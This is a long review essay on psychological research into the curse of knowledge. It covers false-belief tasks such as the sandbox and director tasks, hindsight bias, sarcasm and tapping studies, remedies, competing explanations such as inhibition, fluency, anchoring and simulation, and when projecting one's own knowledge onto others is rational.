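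### The sandbox task

Researchers can also detect a slight pull by letting people answer anywhere along a line. For *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) built a box about a metre and a half long and filled it with Styrofoam packing pieces. In one story, Judy's father buries a flower in the box and goes to find a shovel. While he is away, Judy digs up the flower and buries it either 15 or 36 centimetres from the first spot. The participant then spends 45 seconds looking for Wally in a picture book, which makes it harder to keep their eyes fixed on the right place, before pointing to where the father will look.

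The correct answer is the first spot. The measure of bias is how far the participant's finger lands from it toward the second spot. In a control condition, Judy leaves the flower where it is and buries some plant food at the second spot. The participant still has to remember two places, but the father's belief about the flower is true.

When the two spots were 36 centimetres apart, adults pointed significantly further towards the flower's new position than adults in the control condition did (d = 0.76). When the spots were 15 centimetres apart, the difference was not significant. Each condition had only about 20 adults, so the estimate of 0.76 is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a tiny effect to an enormous one.

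Sommerville and colleagues also introduced a stricter control, which asks participants where they remember the object being at first. The correct spot is the same as in the false-belief question, but participants don't have to think about anyone else's mind. Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018) used this control online in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self-other and memory-belief distinctions*. In an earlier study, they had found the expected larger bias on false-belief questions, which averaged 5.1%, compared with 1.4% on memory questions. But they had also found a bias as large as the false-belief one when they asked where an out-of-date film would show the object. That suggested a general difficulty with any outdated record of the world, whether or not it was in someone's head.

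In their 2018 study, Samuel and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. All participants answered some questions from their own memory and others about a character in the story. For the character questions, one group was asked where he remembered the object being, another where he believed it was, and the third where he would look for it. The first experiment had 153 participants after exclusions, or about 50 in each group. The researchers found no evidence that the wording made a difference, or that people were more biased about the character than when answering from their own memory. They concluded that the sandbox task may not be sensitive enough to produce consistent effects in young adults.

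O'Connor and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some of the apparent bias may come from people who got the question wrong. They cite a large 2021 sandbox study in which adults' answers formed two clusters, one near the object's first position and one near its second. Researchers usually count an answer in the second cluster as an extreme case of bias, but the participant may have forgotten whether the character saw the object move, or lost track of which spot came first. Such mistakes are more likely on the belief question because participants must remember an extra fact and draw a conclusion from it.

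When O'Connor and colleagues removed every adult under 65 who had given an answer at least 14 inches from the correct spot, the remaining difference between belief and memory questions was less than half an inch and no longer significant. A minority of very wrong answers had therefore produced much of the effect, but this result doesn't explain why those people were wrong. The curse of knowledge is one possible reason, as it is for three-year-olds in the classic task, so the exclusion could have removed the people with the strongest bias along with those who weren't paying attention.

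Inattention is a problem in the online version. Samuel and colleagues included a check question whose correct answer was the object's second position. They excluded 35 people, nearly a fifth of those who had passed the earlier checks, because their answers were less than halfway from the first position to the second.

### Tracking the pull as people answer

Many experiments have found that adults take longer to report someone's false belief than to report where an object really is. This seems to fit the idea that they have to overcome their own knowledge first. O'Connor and colleagues argue that two other differences could produce the same delay. People take longer to answer questions about beliefs than questions about reality, even when the belief is true. They also answer questions about reality more slowly when a character has a false belief, perhaps because they are keeping two conflicting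 locations in mind.

An experiment therefore has to ask about both the object's location and the character's belief, both when that belief is true and when it is false. Suppose people need 1 second to say where some keys are when everyone knows the answer. Asking about a belief adds 0.2 seconds, and making the character's belief false adds 0.1. Without any bias, a question about a false belief should take 1.3 seconds. Only a longer time would be evidence that the participant's own knowledge had slowed the answer further. Statistically, the bias should appear as an interaction between the type of question and the type of belief. O'Connor and colleagues note that most earlier studies with this design had not found this interaction. One study did, but only in the number of errors people made.

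A more direct way to measure the pull of people's own knowledge is to record how they move a computer mouse. Participants watched short videos in which a man hides a set of keys in a red or blue cup while a woman watches. He then moves the keys to the other cup, either in front of her or while she is out of the room. Participants had to say where the keys were, or where the woman thought they were, by moving the cursor from the bottom of the screen to a red or blue box in one of the top corners. If the wrong answer attracts them, the path of the mouse should bend towards it before they reach the right one.

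In the first experiment, 76 people each watched 128 videos. Half the videos ended with questions about unrelated details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, so that participants wouldn't concentrate only on the woman's beliefs. When the woman knew where the keys were, belief questions produced more curved mouse paths than reality questions. When she had a false belief, the two kinds of question produced almost equally curved paths. A bias towards one's own knowledge would cause the opposite pattern. The data favoured the absence of such a bias by about 24 to 1 for the curve of the mouse path, 14 to 1 for response times and 4 to 1 for errors.

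The videos may have weakened participants' memory of where the keys had gone, because when the woman had a false belief, she came back into the room before the question appeared. In the second experiment, with another 76 people in the final sample, the question appeared as soon as the man had moved the keys. Again, none of the measures showed the bias.

The third experiment tested whether participants had been making a special effort to follow the woman's beliefs. O'Connor and colleagues told a new group to do this, and the results changed. These participants were slower to say where the keys really were when the woman was wrong, and their mouse paths bent further towards her mistaken answer. The earlier participants had evidently not been using the same strategy. The result also shows that the method can detect a pull towards another person's belief, at least if it is strong enough.

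These experiments are good evidence against the theory that adults always have to overcome their own knowledge to report someone else's belief, but weaker evidence against a slight bias. O'Connor and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one in the violin task. The tasks also differ in what participants must judge. The woman with the keys can only think they are in one of two places, and a participant who remembers the video can work out which. In the violin task, Vicki might look in the blue container or go to the spot where it used to be, and the participant has to give a probability for each possibility.

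The mouse-tracking results also suggest that interference can run in the other direction, since the woman's false belief made questions about reality harder to answer. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, have since adapted the sandbox task to study how another person's false belief biases people who know the truth.

### Is the bias larger in children?

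The evidence for a substantial effect is better for young children than for adults. In the experiment with Percy the puppet, reported in *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom (2003) found that the bias was stronger in younger children than in older ones. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt put the effect at about 0.59 for three-year-olds and 0.55 for four-year-olds. The original violin study implied that adults were almost as biased, but the replications put them at about a third of that level. The sandbox task also produced much larger differences in children than in adults. When the spots were far apart, d was 1.44 for three-year-olds and 1.30 for five-year-olds.

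Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested whether this bias makes young children fail false-belief tasks. They told 230 children aged three to six stories like the one about Sally, but with four boxes. In two of the stories, the children learned which box the object had been moved to. In the other two, they learned only that it had been moved to a different box. Three-year-olds predicted the character's behaviour significantly better when they didn't know where the object was. In those stories they were as accurate as the five- and six-year-olds.

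Ghrear and colleagues conclude that the classic task measures children's ability to overcome the curse of knowledge, not specifically whether they understand false beliefs. But the improvement could have another explanation. When children don't know where the object is now, the original box is the only one they can definitely connect with it, so a three-year-old might choose that box without thinking about what the character believes. The experiment shows that knowing the location makes the task harder for young children, but it is less conclusive about what they understand when they pass.

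### What size of effect does the evidence support?

For adults in the violin task, the best estimate of the knowledge effect is a d of about 0.20, or five percentage points on the rating for the red container. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the informed person would give the red container the higher rating in about 56% of random pairings of an informed and an uninformed person, compared with 50% if knowledge had no effect.

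On the scale from the 1989 earnings experiment, five points corresponds to a curse weight of about 0.06, roughly a tenth of the weight for people who worked alone in that experiment. Those people had to imagine how the problem would look to someone who didn't know the answer. The violin story describes everything Vicki did and missed, and participants then predict what she will do. The task therefore can't measure how often people fail to consider another person's perspective when nobody has prompted them to.

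Even 0.20 may overestimate how much knowledge interferes with understanding Vicki's false belief. It comes from the ratings for the red container, which may have risen because people gave fewer points to the green and purple ones. The rating for the blue container more directly measures whether people recognise what Vicki believes. Across Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container lowered that rating by a d of only about 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with about 1,900 people.

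## Do people overestimate how well others will understand them or foresee events?

Many everyday judgments about less-informed people are harder than predicting where Vicki will look for her violin. A historian has to judge how a war looked to people who didn't know who would win, and a speaker has to judge how a remark sounds to a listener who has only the words to interpret.

### Foreseeing how a war would end

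Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short descriptions of real but unfamiliar events. One described a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their tactics, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. Students gave a percentage chance to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. The others covered a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients.

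Some students read only the description. For the rest, Fischhoff added a sentence saying how the event had ended. He used all four endings, so three were false. In the first experiment, reading an ending made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This is not necessarily a mistake, because, as Fischhoff points out, someone who learns that the Gurkas won may have learned something about how such wars tend to go.

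His third experiment directly tested the curse of knowledge. He asked 94 other students to guess how students elsewhere, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who had read that the British won guessed that these uninformed students gave a British victory a 39.4% chance, compared with 26.4% among those who had read no ending. When the ending was a Gurka victory, the figures were 42.6% and 24.5%. The bias went in the same direction for 14 of the 16 endings and averaged 8.7 points. The average guesses of students who had read no ending differed by only about 3.5 points from what uninformed students had actually said.

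Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One line of the description says British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In the first experiment, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who read no ending rated it 4.28. In the third, students expected people who didn't know the ending to have noticed patterns that they themselves saw only because they knew it. An observer who makes this mistake will think a general caught by surprise ignored a clear warning.

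*Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on the subject and notes that the bias appears across ages and cultures, and in settings such as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students who knew the ending answered as they thought they would have without knowing it. With 890 participants, they found an average effect size (d) of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 hindsight experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average d of 0.40 for that replication.

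But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, which both examined symptoms of depression as well. The 2025 team concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Given Chen's large samples and the many other studies, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that people project their knowledge of an outcome onto their peers is less direct, because Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people judge themselves, not their peers.

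### Pictures, quiz questions and experts

In one task described by Ghrear and colleagues, a blurred picture of a common object gradually becomes clear on a screen. Some participants first see the clear picture, then estimate when someone their own age who hasn't seen it will recognise the object. Both children and adults guess too early. In a study of people aged 3 to 95, this bias was largest in preschool children and older adults.

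Tullis and Feder studied how people's estimates of what others know change as they become more familiar with a set of facts. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw each correct answer, and then estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through the set three times. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions, so the researchers knew the true percentages.

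By the third round, the students knew far more of the answers, but their average estimate was further from the truth (d = 0.28), and they were less able to tell which questions other people would find easy or hard (d = 0.34). The second problem may matter more to a teacher, because a teacher who can't tell which topics are difficult won't know where to spend the time. A teacher who expects too much of a class by the same amount on every topic can slow down.

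This seems to conflict with the suggestion by Loewenstein and colleagues that learning the answer to a trivia question often improves predictions. But the students in this experiment saw the correct answer before every estimate, even in the first round. The later difference was that they no longer struggled with the questions. Finding out an answer once may therefore have a different effect from knowing it well.

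In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts' predictions were the least accurate because they underestimated the time most. They also underestimated how many errors novices would make, according to a summary by the management website Think Insights. Experts may have been unusually quick learners, so an accurate memory of their own progress could also have misled them. To address this, Hinds ran a second study in which she controlled how much expertise people acquired, and those with more expertise again made less accurate predictions. People with an intermediate level of skill may be the best judges, since they know what the task involves and have learned it recently.

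### Sarcasm that the listener can't detect

In 1994, Boaz Keysar tested whether readers can tell how a remark will sound to someone who knows less than they do. In one of his stories, June recommends a restaurant to Mark. He eats there and leaves her a message saying that the meal was "marvelous, just marvelous". Some readers learned that the food and service had been poor, and others that they had been excellent, but June knows only what the message says.

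Among readers who knew the meal had been bad, 59% thought June would take the message as sarcastic, compared with 3% of those who knew it had been good. Mark's message was the same in both versions, so what readers knew about the meal should have made no difference. Keysar called this mistake the illusory transparency of intention.

In a later version, the meal was bad but Mark wanted to hide his opinion, and readers expected June to think he was sincere. So they were not simply assuming that she knew about the meal. They seem to have assumed that she would understand whatever he wanted her to understand. Keysar (1998), in *Language users as problem solvers*, argued that listeners have a similar problem. In his view, they begin with what a sentence means from their own perspective and infer the speaker's intention from that, rather than considering everything the sentence could mean and then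 looking for what the speaker intended.

Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000), in *Illusory transparency revisited*, got the same result with Keysar's original stories, but doubted his explanation after adding control stories. Mark's behaviour is odd, because people don't usually leave a sarcastic message for someone who can't recognise the sarcasm. Readers may have been trying to make sense of an uncooperative character. In a follow-up, *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?*, the same researchers pointed out that readers' answers varied greatly between experiments. They blamed demand characteristics, features of an experiment that suggest to participants what answer the researcher wants. A reader who has just learned about a terrible meal and is then asked about sarcasm may assume that the meal is meant to matter.

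### Do speakers know when they have been understood?

In 2002, Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences to listeners, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and used a picture to show the speakers which meaning to convey. The speakers thought that listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time. People who overheard the speakers expected listeners to understand only 56% of the time, so the speakers' error was not just general optimism about communication. A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle may hear a clear pause after "woman" that the listener doesn't notice. Later research found that people overestimate their clarity even more with close friends than with strangers.

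In 2005, Justin Kruger and colleagues found similar overconfidence among people who sent sarcastic emails. One of their examples, quoted in the magazine Discover, is "Blues Brothers, 2000—now that's a sequel". The writer knows that this is a joke and can imagine the stress on "that's", but the reader sees only the words. Recipients still interpreted the messages correctly 84% of the time, so the senders were not bad at communicating, but they underestimated how often they would be misunderstood.

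The most famous example has the largest gap between expectation and reality. Newton (1990), in *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, asked people to choose a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", from a list of 25 and tap out its rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. Most people know the study from Chip and Dan Heath's account, which The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* reprints. The tappers tapped 120 songs in all and expected listeners to recognise about half, but listeners identified only three (2.5%).

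Tappers presumably hear the tune in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only knocks. That plausibly explains the gap between 50% and 2.5%, but the gap doesn't show how much of the error came from knowing the song, because someone who had never tried to recognise a tapped rhythm might also think it was easier than it is. The study is also an unpublished doctoral dissertation without the kind of replication record that the hindsight and violin experiments have, so although it illustrates the curse of knowledge memorably, it is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

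### The director task

Listeners can also mistakenly interpret a speaker's words using information that the speaker lacks. In the director task, a participant moves objects around a grid of open compartments while a "director" on the other side gives instructions. Some compartments have a back panel, so only the participant can see what is in them. Suppose the director asks for "the small candle" when there are three candles and the smallest is hidden from the director. The director must mean the smaller of the two that both people can see. Participants often look at the hidden candle first, and some reach for it.

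Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, made the difference in knowledge even more obvious by having participants hide an object in a bag themselves. For example, a participant might hide a roll of tape, and the director would then ask them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette in open view. Participants knew the director had no idea what was in the bag, but often thought she meant the hidden object, and sometimes tried to move the bag. They did so even when they believed the director thought something else was inside. The researchers concluded that adults can distinguish their own beliefs from other people's, but do not reliably use this ability to interpret what others do.

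*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* argues that participants' mistakes come from reasonable expectations about speakers. Its experiments compared directors who followed a script with directors who chose their own words, and the scripted instructions were unusually uninformative. A director who knows that some objects are hidden from her has reason to be specific and say "the cassette tape". If listeners expect this care, they don't need to check every instruction against what the speaker can see, and they make mistakes when the experimenters' script leaves out the detail they rely on.

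In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) questions what the task measures. A participant could score perfectly by ignoring the hidden compartments, without thinking about what the director knows. Mistakes could likewise come from difficulty ignoring a conspicuous object. The task is also artificial because participants must assume that the director knows only about objects she can see, whereas people in ordinary conversation often talk about things out of sight.

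To test this, Rubio-Fernández had 21 pairs of students play a version on two computers. Each screen showed four cells, one of them grey. The follower, who took instructions from the director, could see an object in the grey cell and had learned that the director's grey cell was empty. In the second half of the game, without telling either player, Rubio-Fernández moved the grey cell on the director's screen so that the director could see the object the follower thought was hidden. A director who saw an orange fish and a blue fish would now ask for "the orange fish". A follower who believed that the director could see only one fish had reason to wonder why she mentioned the colour.

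Sixteen of the 21 followers said afterwards that they had suspected the director could see the hidden object, and all could give examples. They looked at the grey cell less and less during the first half of the game, then more and more during the second. Four followers noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. By the usual standard, these four would count as the best at taking the director's perspective, although they had paid the least attention to what she knew.

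This is good evidence that people can look at a hidden object without having forgotten the speaker's perspective. But the experiment can't explain why people in earlier ones clicked on the wrong object, because followers in this version, which had only four cells, never did. Followers were also asked directly afterwards whether they had suspected that the director could see into the grey cell, which may have encouraged some to say yes.

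Evidence also suggests that attention is only part of the problem. In 2010, Ian Apperly and colleagues found that people made more mistakes when they had to work out which objects a director could see than when they followed a simple rule to ignore objects on a dark background, even though both versions required them to ignore the same kind of distraction. Legg, Olivier and colleagues likewise found that mistakes depended on whether participants had to take someone else's perspective (*Error rate on the director's task is influenced by the need to take another's perspective*, 2017).

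In a 2015 study by Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues, however, people did about as well when a picture of a camera replaced the director. The researchers took this to mean that participants were working out lines of sight rather than thinking about a mind. Rubio-Fernández replies that their director was only a picture of a person, so neither version contained anyone with beliefs to consider.

The director task probably requires both attention and perspective-taking, but it does not directly measure the curse of knowledge in the sense of a mistaken estimate of what another person knows. A participant who reaches for the bag would probably say, if asked, that the director doesn't know what is in it. The mistake shows that people can know that a speaker lacks some information and still fail to take this into account when they interpret her words.

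### Are these effects larger than in false-belief tasks?

Fischhoff's results can be put on the same scale as the earnings and violin experiments. The chances students gave an event's four outcomes add up to 100%, so they average 25%. Someone who projected the ending completely would therefore have raised its chance by an average of 75 points. The actual rise was 8.7 points, which gives a curse weight of about 0.12. That is roughly twice the 0.06 in the large violin replications but far below the 0.6 for people who predicted earnings forecasts alone. Chen's d of 0.60 is three times the violin estimate, although it concerns people's judgments about themselves.

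Hindsight bias is therefore better established and somewhat larger than the bias adults show in the violin task. Researchers have repeated Keysar's sarcasm result, but they disagree about what explains it and about what explains mistakes in the director task.

One likely reason for the larger effect is that participants have fewer cues to what an uninformed person would think than in the violin task. They can't tell from the description of a war how convincing it would be to someone who didn't know the result. They have to judge the evidence as if they didn't know the result themselves, and Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that knowing it has already changed how the evidence looks to them. This explanation doesn't apply to the director task, in which participants can see exactly which objects are hidden. Their difficulty may come from having to use that information quickly while following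 instructions about something else.

### Which remedies work?

Telling people to disregard what they know has little effect. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not read the ending, their bias was 9.2 points, not significantly different from the 10.8 points for students who had no such instruction. Tullis and Feder cite later studies in which neither explicit warnings about the bias nor instructions to focus on the other person's perspective reduced it. They also tried to make people rely less on their own knowledge, but this did not improve estimates of what novices know.

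Hinds tried to correct experts' predictions by asking them to remember what it was like to be a beginner, and in other ways, but people with more expertise resisted these methods. An expert may remember that learning was hard without remembering which steps caused the trouble or how long they took.

A more promising method is to give people a specific task instead of a general warning. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists read a case history and estimated the probability they would have given each possible diagnosis. Knowing the correct diagnosis biased them less if they first had to write down a reason why each alternative might have been right. This makes people reconsider evidence that seems irrelevant once they know the outcome. But the neuropsychologists were judging what they themselves would have thought, so it is less certain that the method would improve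 their judgments of other people.

It may be better to ask people who don't have the knowledge, as with the puzzles that Loewenstein and colleagues used. A teacher or writer may learn more from showing a draft to a few newcomers than from imagining their reactions.

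## Why does the bias arise, and when is it reasonable to assume others know what you know?

General warnings do little to reduce the curse of knowledge, and psychologists disagree about why it persists. People may be unable to set aside what they know, or may mistake a fact that feels familiar for one that is widely known. They may start from their own view and stop adjusting too soon, or carry over their own beliefs when they imagine being someone else. Assuming that others know what you know is also often correct, so some of what looks like bias may be good judgment.

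### Failing to hold back what one knows

On one account, a known fact comes to mind automatically, and people have to suppress it before they can reason as if they didn't know it. Psychologists call this suppression inhibition. It is part of a theory of how people understand beliefs, developed by Alan Leslie and colleagues and summarised by O'Connor and colleagues. An innate mechanism lists the beliefs another person might hold, including one's own belief, so anyone predicting where Sally will look for her ball must first reject its real location.

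If this is right, people who are worse at suppressing automatic responses should show more bias. Bernstein (2021), in *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning from Preschool to Old Age*, tested this in 708 people aged 3 to 98. Children under six had to say "day" when they saw a picture of the moon and "night" when they saw the sun. Everyone else took a Stroop test, in which they had to name the colour a word appeared in, such as blue for the word "green" shown in blue. Neither test predicted how much hindsight bias people showed, or how much their own knowledge affected their answers in the sandbox task.

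This counts against inhibition as the main cause, though not decisively, because a Stroop score is the difference between a person's results on two kinds of trial, and such scores often measure individuals poorly. Ghrear and colleagues cite other studies that did find a role for inhibition, but argue that it can't explain which facts produce the bias. In two experiments, researchers taught children the answers to factual questions, then asked how many other children would know them. Learning an answer biased the children's estimates only if the answer was familiar. Children have to set aside unfamiliar answers too, so those should also have caused some bias, unless the children remembered them so weakly that there was little to suppress.

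Tullis and Feder tested inhibition with their trivia questions. Whether a student got a question right, and how long they took, is a clue to how hard other people will find it. Tullis and Feder calculated how heavily students relied on this clue and how useful it was. If students can't hold back their own knowledge, they should rely on the clue too much, and more so as they learn the answers.

In the first of three rounds, students relied too much on whether they could answer a question themselves when judging whether others could. As they learned, their reliance on this clue fell faster than its usefulness did. By the third round they were answering 88% of the questions correctly, up from 43%, so getting one right was no longer a good clue to whether others would. Tullis and Feder conclude that learning makes people worse at judging what others know because it takes away a good clue, not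 because people rely too heavily on their own knowledge.

That is a good explanation of why the students became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, but a less convincing one of why they expected too many people to know the answers. The true average was 44%, while the students' average estimate rose from 53% to 57%. In a second experiment, this overestimate grew only for questions whose answers the students had seen. Tullis and Feder's analysis measures how estimates vary from one question to the next. If a student added ten points to every question because all the answers now seemed obvious, the analysis would not show that they were relying too much on their own experience.

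### Mistaking familiarity for common knowledge

Fluency is the ease with which the mind processes something. Ghrear and colleagues point out that it is normally a useful signal, because what is easy to process is often familiar. But people can misjudge where the ease comes from. Someone who has just read the answer to a quiz question finds the question easy, and may conclude that it is easy for everyone.

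If fluency causes the bias, making a question more familiar should raise people's estimates of how many others know the answer, even when they don't know it themselves. *A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge?* (Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on fluency with a total of 359 undergraduates. The students read questions about obscure facts, sometimes with the answers and sometimes without, and later estimated how many of their peers would know the answers to these questions and to new ones (method described in *Fluency misattribution and auditory hindsight bias*, Bernstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). They gave higher estimates for the questions they had already seen, even when they had not seen the answers.

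Inhibition can't explain this result, because someone who has read a question without learning the answer has nothing to suppress. Birch and colleagues conclude that fluency alone can produce the bias. Fluency may not be the usual cause, though, when people do know the answer.

Bernstein and colleagues looked for the same process in hearing. Participants heard recordings of common words, such as "leaf" and "muffin", up to six times each. Later they heard muffled versions and estimated what percentage of their peers could identify them. Some participants also heard the clear word again just before each muffled one. The number of earlier hearings made little difference to these participants' estimates, but it did affect the estimates of those who had no such reminder.

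The researchers took this as evidence that repetition and knowing the answer both work through fluency. A rival theory, which attributes hindsight bias to how surprising people find the correct answer, predicts that the two effects would add together. But the result might instead arise because someone who has just heard "muffin" already knows what the muffled word is, so they learn nothing more from having heard it earlier. Without that reminder, people are more likely to recognise the word if they have heard it earlier, so more of them have knowledge to project. The quiz questions without answers are a better test because they separate familiarity from knowledge.

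Fluency can explain why a specific warning might work when a general one doesn't. Bernstein and colleagues cite research with blurred pictures in which the bias disappeared once the task made it obvious to people that having seen the clear picture was affecting their judgments. People who know why a picture seems easy to recognise can allow for it, but they don't learn the reason from a general warning about bias.

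One of Tullis and Feder's results is harder to reconcile with fluency. In their third experiment, students no longer had to answer each question before estimating how many others would know it. Half of the questions appeared with their answers, and the students learned many of those answers. On a final test, they got 76% of those questions right, compared with 33% of the rest. Yet the accuracy of their estimates did not change significantly over three rounds. If familiarity drives the bias, seeing an answer a second and third time should have increased the bias, unless most of the effect comes from seeing the answer once.

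### Starting from one's own view

In 2004, Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people estimate what others think by starting from their own view (the anchor) and adjusting in steps until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Suppose a comedian finds a joke obvious but thinks it plausible that anywhere from 50% to 80% of the audience will get it. The comedian starts from 100% and stops at 80%, while someone who started from zero with the same plausible range would stop at 50%.

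If adjustment takes effort, people should be more biased when they are in a hurry and less biased when they have a reason to be careful. Epley and colleagues found that time pressure increased the bias and payment for accuracy reduced it. But Tullis and Feder cite a 1995 study in which rewards and penalties did not reduce the bias in accounting decisions, and the traders in the 1989 experiment remained biased even though they were paid for accuracy. Effort may help only when people can tell how far they need to adjust.

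The experiment with Percy the puppet is a problem for this theory, because children projected their knowledge onto him but not their ignorance. Inhibition and fluency both explain the difference, since a child who doesn't know the answer has nothing to suppress and no feeling of ease to misread. Anchoring can explain it only if we also assume that people who don't know the answer have no starting point.

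The mouse-tracking experiments are also difficult to explain by anchoring, because O'Connor and colleagues found no sign that participants started towards their own answer.

### Simulating another mind

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds* that people often predict what others will do by pretending to be in their position. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, decide what they would do, and expect the other person to do the same. For this to work, they have to keep their own beliefs out of the pretence, which Goldman calls quarantine. Someone predicting where Vicki will look for her violin may imagine believing, as she does, that it is in the blue container, but let in their own knowledge that it is now in the red one.

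The main alternative is that people keep a record of what someone else believes without adopting the belief. In an example from Samuel and colleagues, a person knows that gold is in the east side of a yard, but a man believes it is in the west. If the person only thinks "he believes the gold is in the west side of the yard", they have no reason to dig there. But if they simulate his belief, they briefly treat the gold as being in the west, and this might affect where they dig. Samuel and colleagues' 2025 experiments therefore tested whether someone else's false belief influences people who know better.

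Two people stood at a metre-long trough of damp sand and watched an experimenter bury a ping-pong ball. The experimenter later moved the ball, sometimes while one of the two was out of the room. The person who had seen the move then marked where they thought the ball was. In the first experiment, with 34 participants, the marks were about a centimetre closer to the original spot when the other person wrongly believed the ball was still there. The difference appeared only when participants had just named the colour of the other person's glove. It disappeared when they instead had to say which hand the glove was on, although the researchers had expected this task to strengthen the effect by making participants take the other person's point of view. A second experiment, with 34 new participants and no gloves, found about the same difference as the first.

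Because a centimetre is a small difference, Samuel and colleagues ran a stricter test with 64 people. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants now learned that the ball had moved but not where, so knowledge of its true location could not hide the other person's influence. Their guesses averaged 31.4 centimetres from the original spot when the other person believed the ball was still there, and 28.3 centimetres when the other person also knew it had moved. If the false belief had influenced participants, the first distance should have been shorter. The difference was not significant, and the data favoured no effect by about 3.5 to 1, short of the researchers' preset standard of 6 to 1.

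Samuel and colleagues conclude that the results fit better with people keeping others' beliefs separate from their own. They caution that participants may have doubted the experimenter's word that the ball had moved, and that guessing may work differently from searching for something when you know where it is.

Their experiments are only an indirect test of Goldman's explanation of the curse of knowledge. They tested whether imagining another person's belief affects people's own actions, whereas the curse requires people's own beliefs to affect what they imagine. A simulation could fail in one direction and not the other. In another experiment, Samuel and colleagues asked participants where the other person thought the ball was. The answers were very accurate, with no significant pull towards the true location, so the sand trough task produced no curse of knowledge for simulation to explain.

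### When projection gives the right answer

These explanations all treat the influence of people's own knowledge as a mistake, but outside the laboratory the other person may well have the same information. The right curse weight is then q, the probability that the other person has it, as when the lawyer thinks the newspaper reader may have seen the email.

Suppose Nadia hears on local radio that a bridge will be closed tomorrow. Her colleague Tom drives across it to work. If he knows about the closure, he will put his chance of arriving on time at 20%, and if he doesn't, at 90%. Nadia thinks 60% of people in the town have heard the news, and she has no other information about Tom. Her best prediction of his estimate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90, or 48%. If she tried to avoid the curse of knowledge by ignoring the closure, she would predict 90%, which is 42 points too high on average.

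If Nadia instead predicts 34%, her weight is (90 − 34) / (90 − 20) = 0.8. Only the 0.2 above 0.6 is bias. In Madarász's model of information projection, this corresponds to a ρ of 0.5, because she has raised her estimate of the probability that Tom knows from 60% to 80%, halfway to certainty.

Now suppose Nadia learns that Tom has been on a long flight since before the announcement and can't have heard it. Then q is zero, and the right prediction is 90%. If she says 69%, her weight is 0.3, much lower than before, but all of it is error. Participants in laboratory experiments usually also know that the other person lacks their information. For a weight of 0.3 to be reasonable in the 1989 market, the traders would have needed to think there was a 30% chance that the forecasters had seen earnings figures that weren't on their pages.

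This defence is more plausible when the measured bias is very small. In the large replications of the violin task, a participant who thought there was a slight chance that Vicki had seen her sister move the violin would give much the same answers as one with a slight curse of knowledge.

In hindsight judgments, q is zero for the outcome itself, because nobody could have known it in advance. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. Six scientists and a former official met there and concluded that it was impossible to predict a major earthquake. Six days later, an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for failing to warn the public adequately, although a higher court later cleared the scientists. A judge may reasonably use the earthquake to look for warning signs that the experts missed. But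 the judge has to assess those signs as they looked before the earthquake, and hindsight bias makes that difficult.

In everyday life, people rarely know q and have to estimate it, and their own knowledge is useful evidence. Robyn Dawes made this argument about opinions in 1989. He pointed out that your own opinion is a sample of one from the population, so ignoring it would be a mistake. People who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people do, which psychologists had long treated as a bias.

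The same reasoning can apply to knowledge. Suppose you have no idea how many people know a fact, so every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. Your best estimate is 50%. It rises to two-thirds if you then find that you know the fact, and falls to one-third if you find that you don't. Two people could therefore differ by 33 points without either being biased, so a gap between the estimates of people who know an answer and people who don't isn't enough to prove a curse of knowledge. Researchers also need to compare the estimates with the true percentage, or give the answer to randomly chosen people.

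Your own case should count for much less once you have other evidence. If you had already asked 18 people and found that four knew the fact, your best estimate would be 25%. Discovering that you know it too should raise the estimate only to about 29%.

In 1987, Stephen Hoch tested whether projection helps in practice by comparing people's predictions of others' opinions with what the others thought. Many people would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own opinions. Tullis and Feder's third experiment gives similar evidence about knowledge. Students gave their own experience an average weight of 0.52 for questions whose answers they never saw, almost exactly the 0.51 that was warranted.

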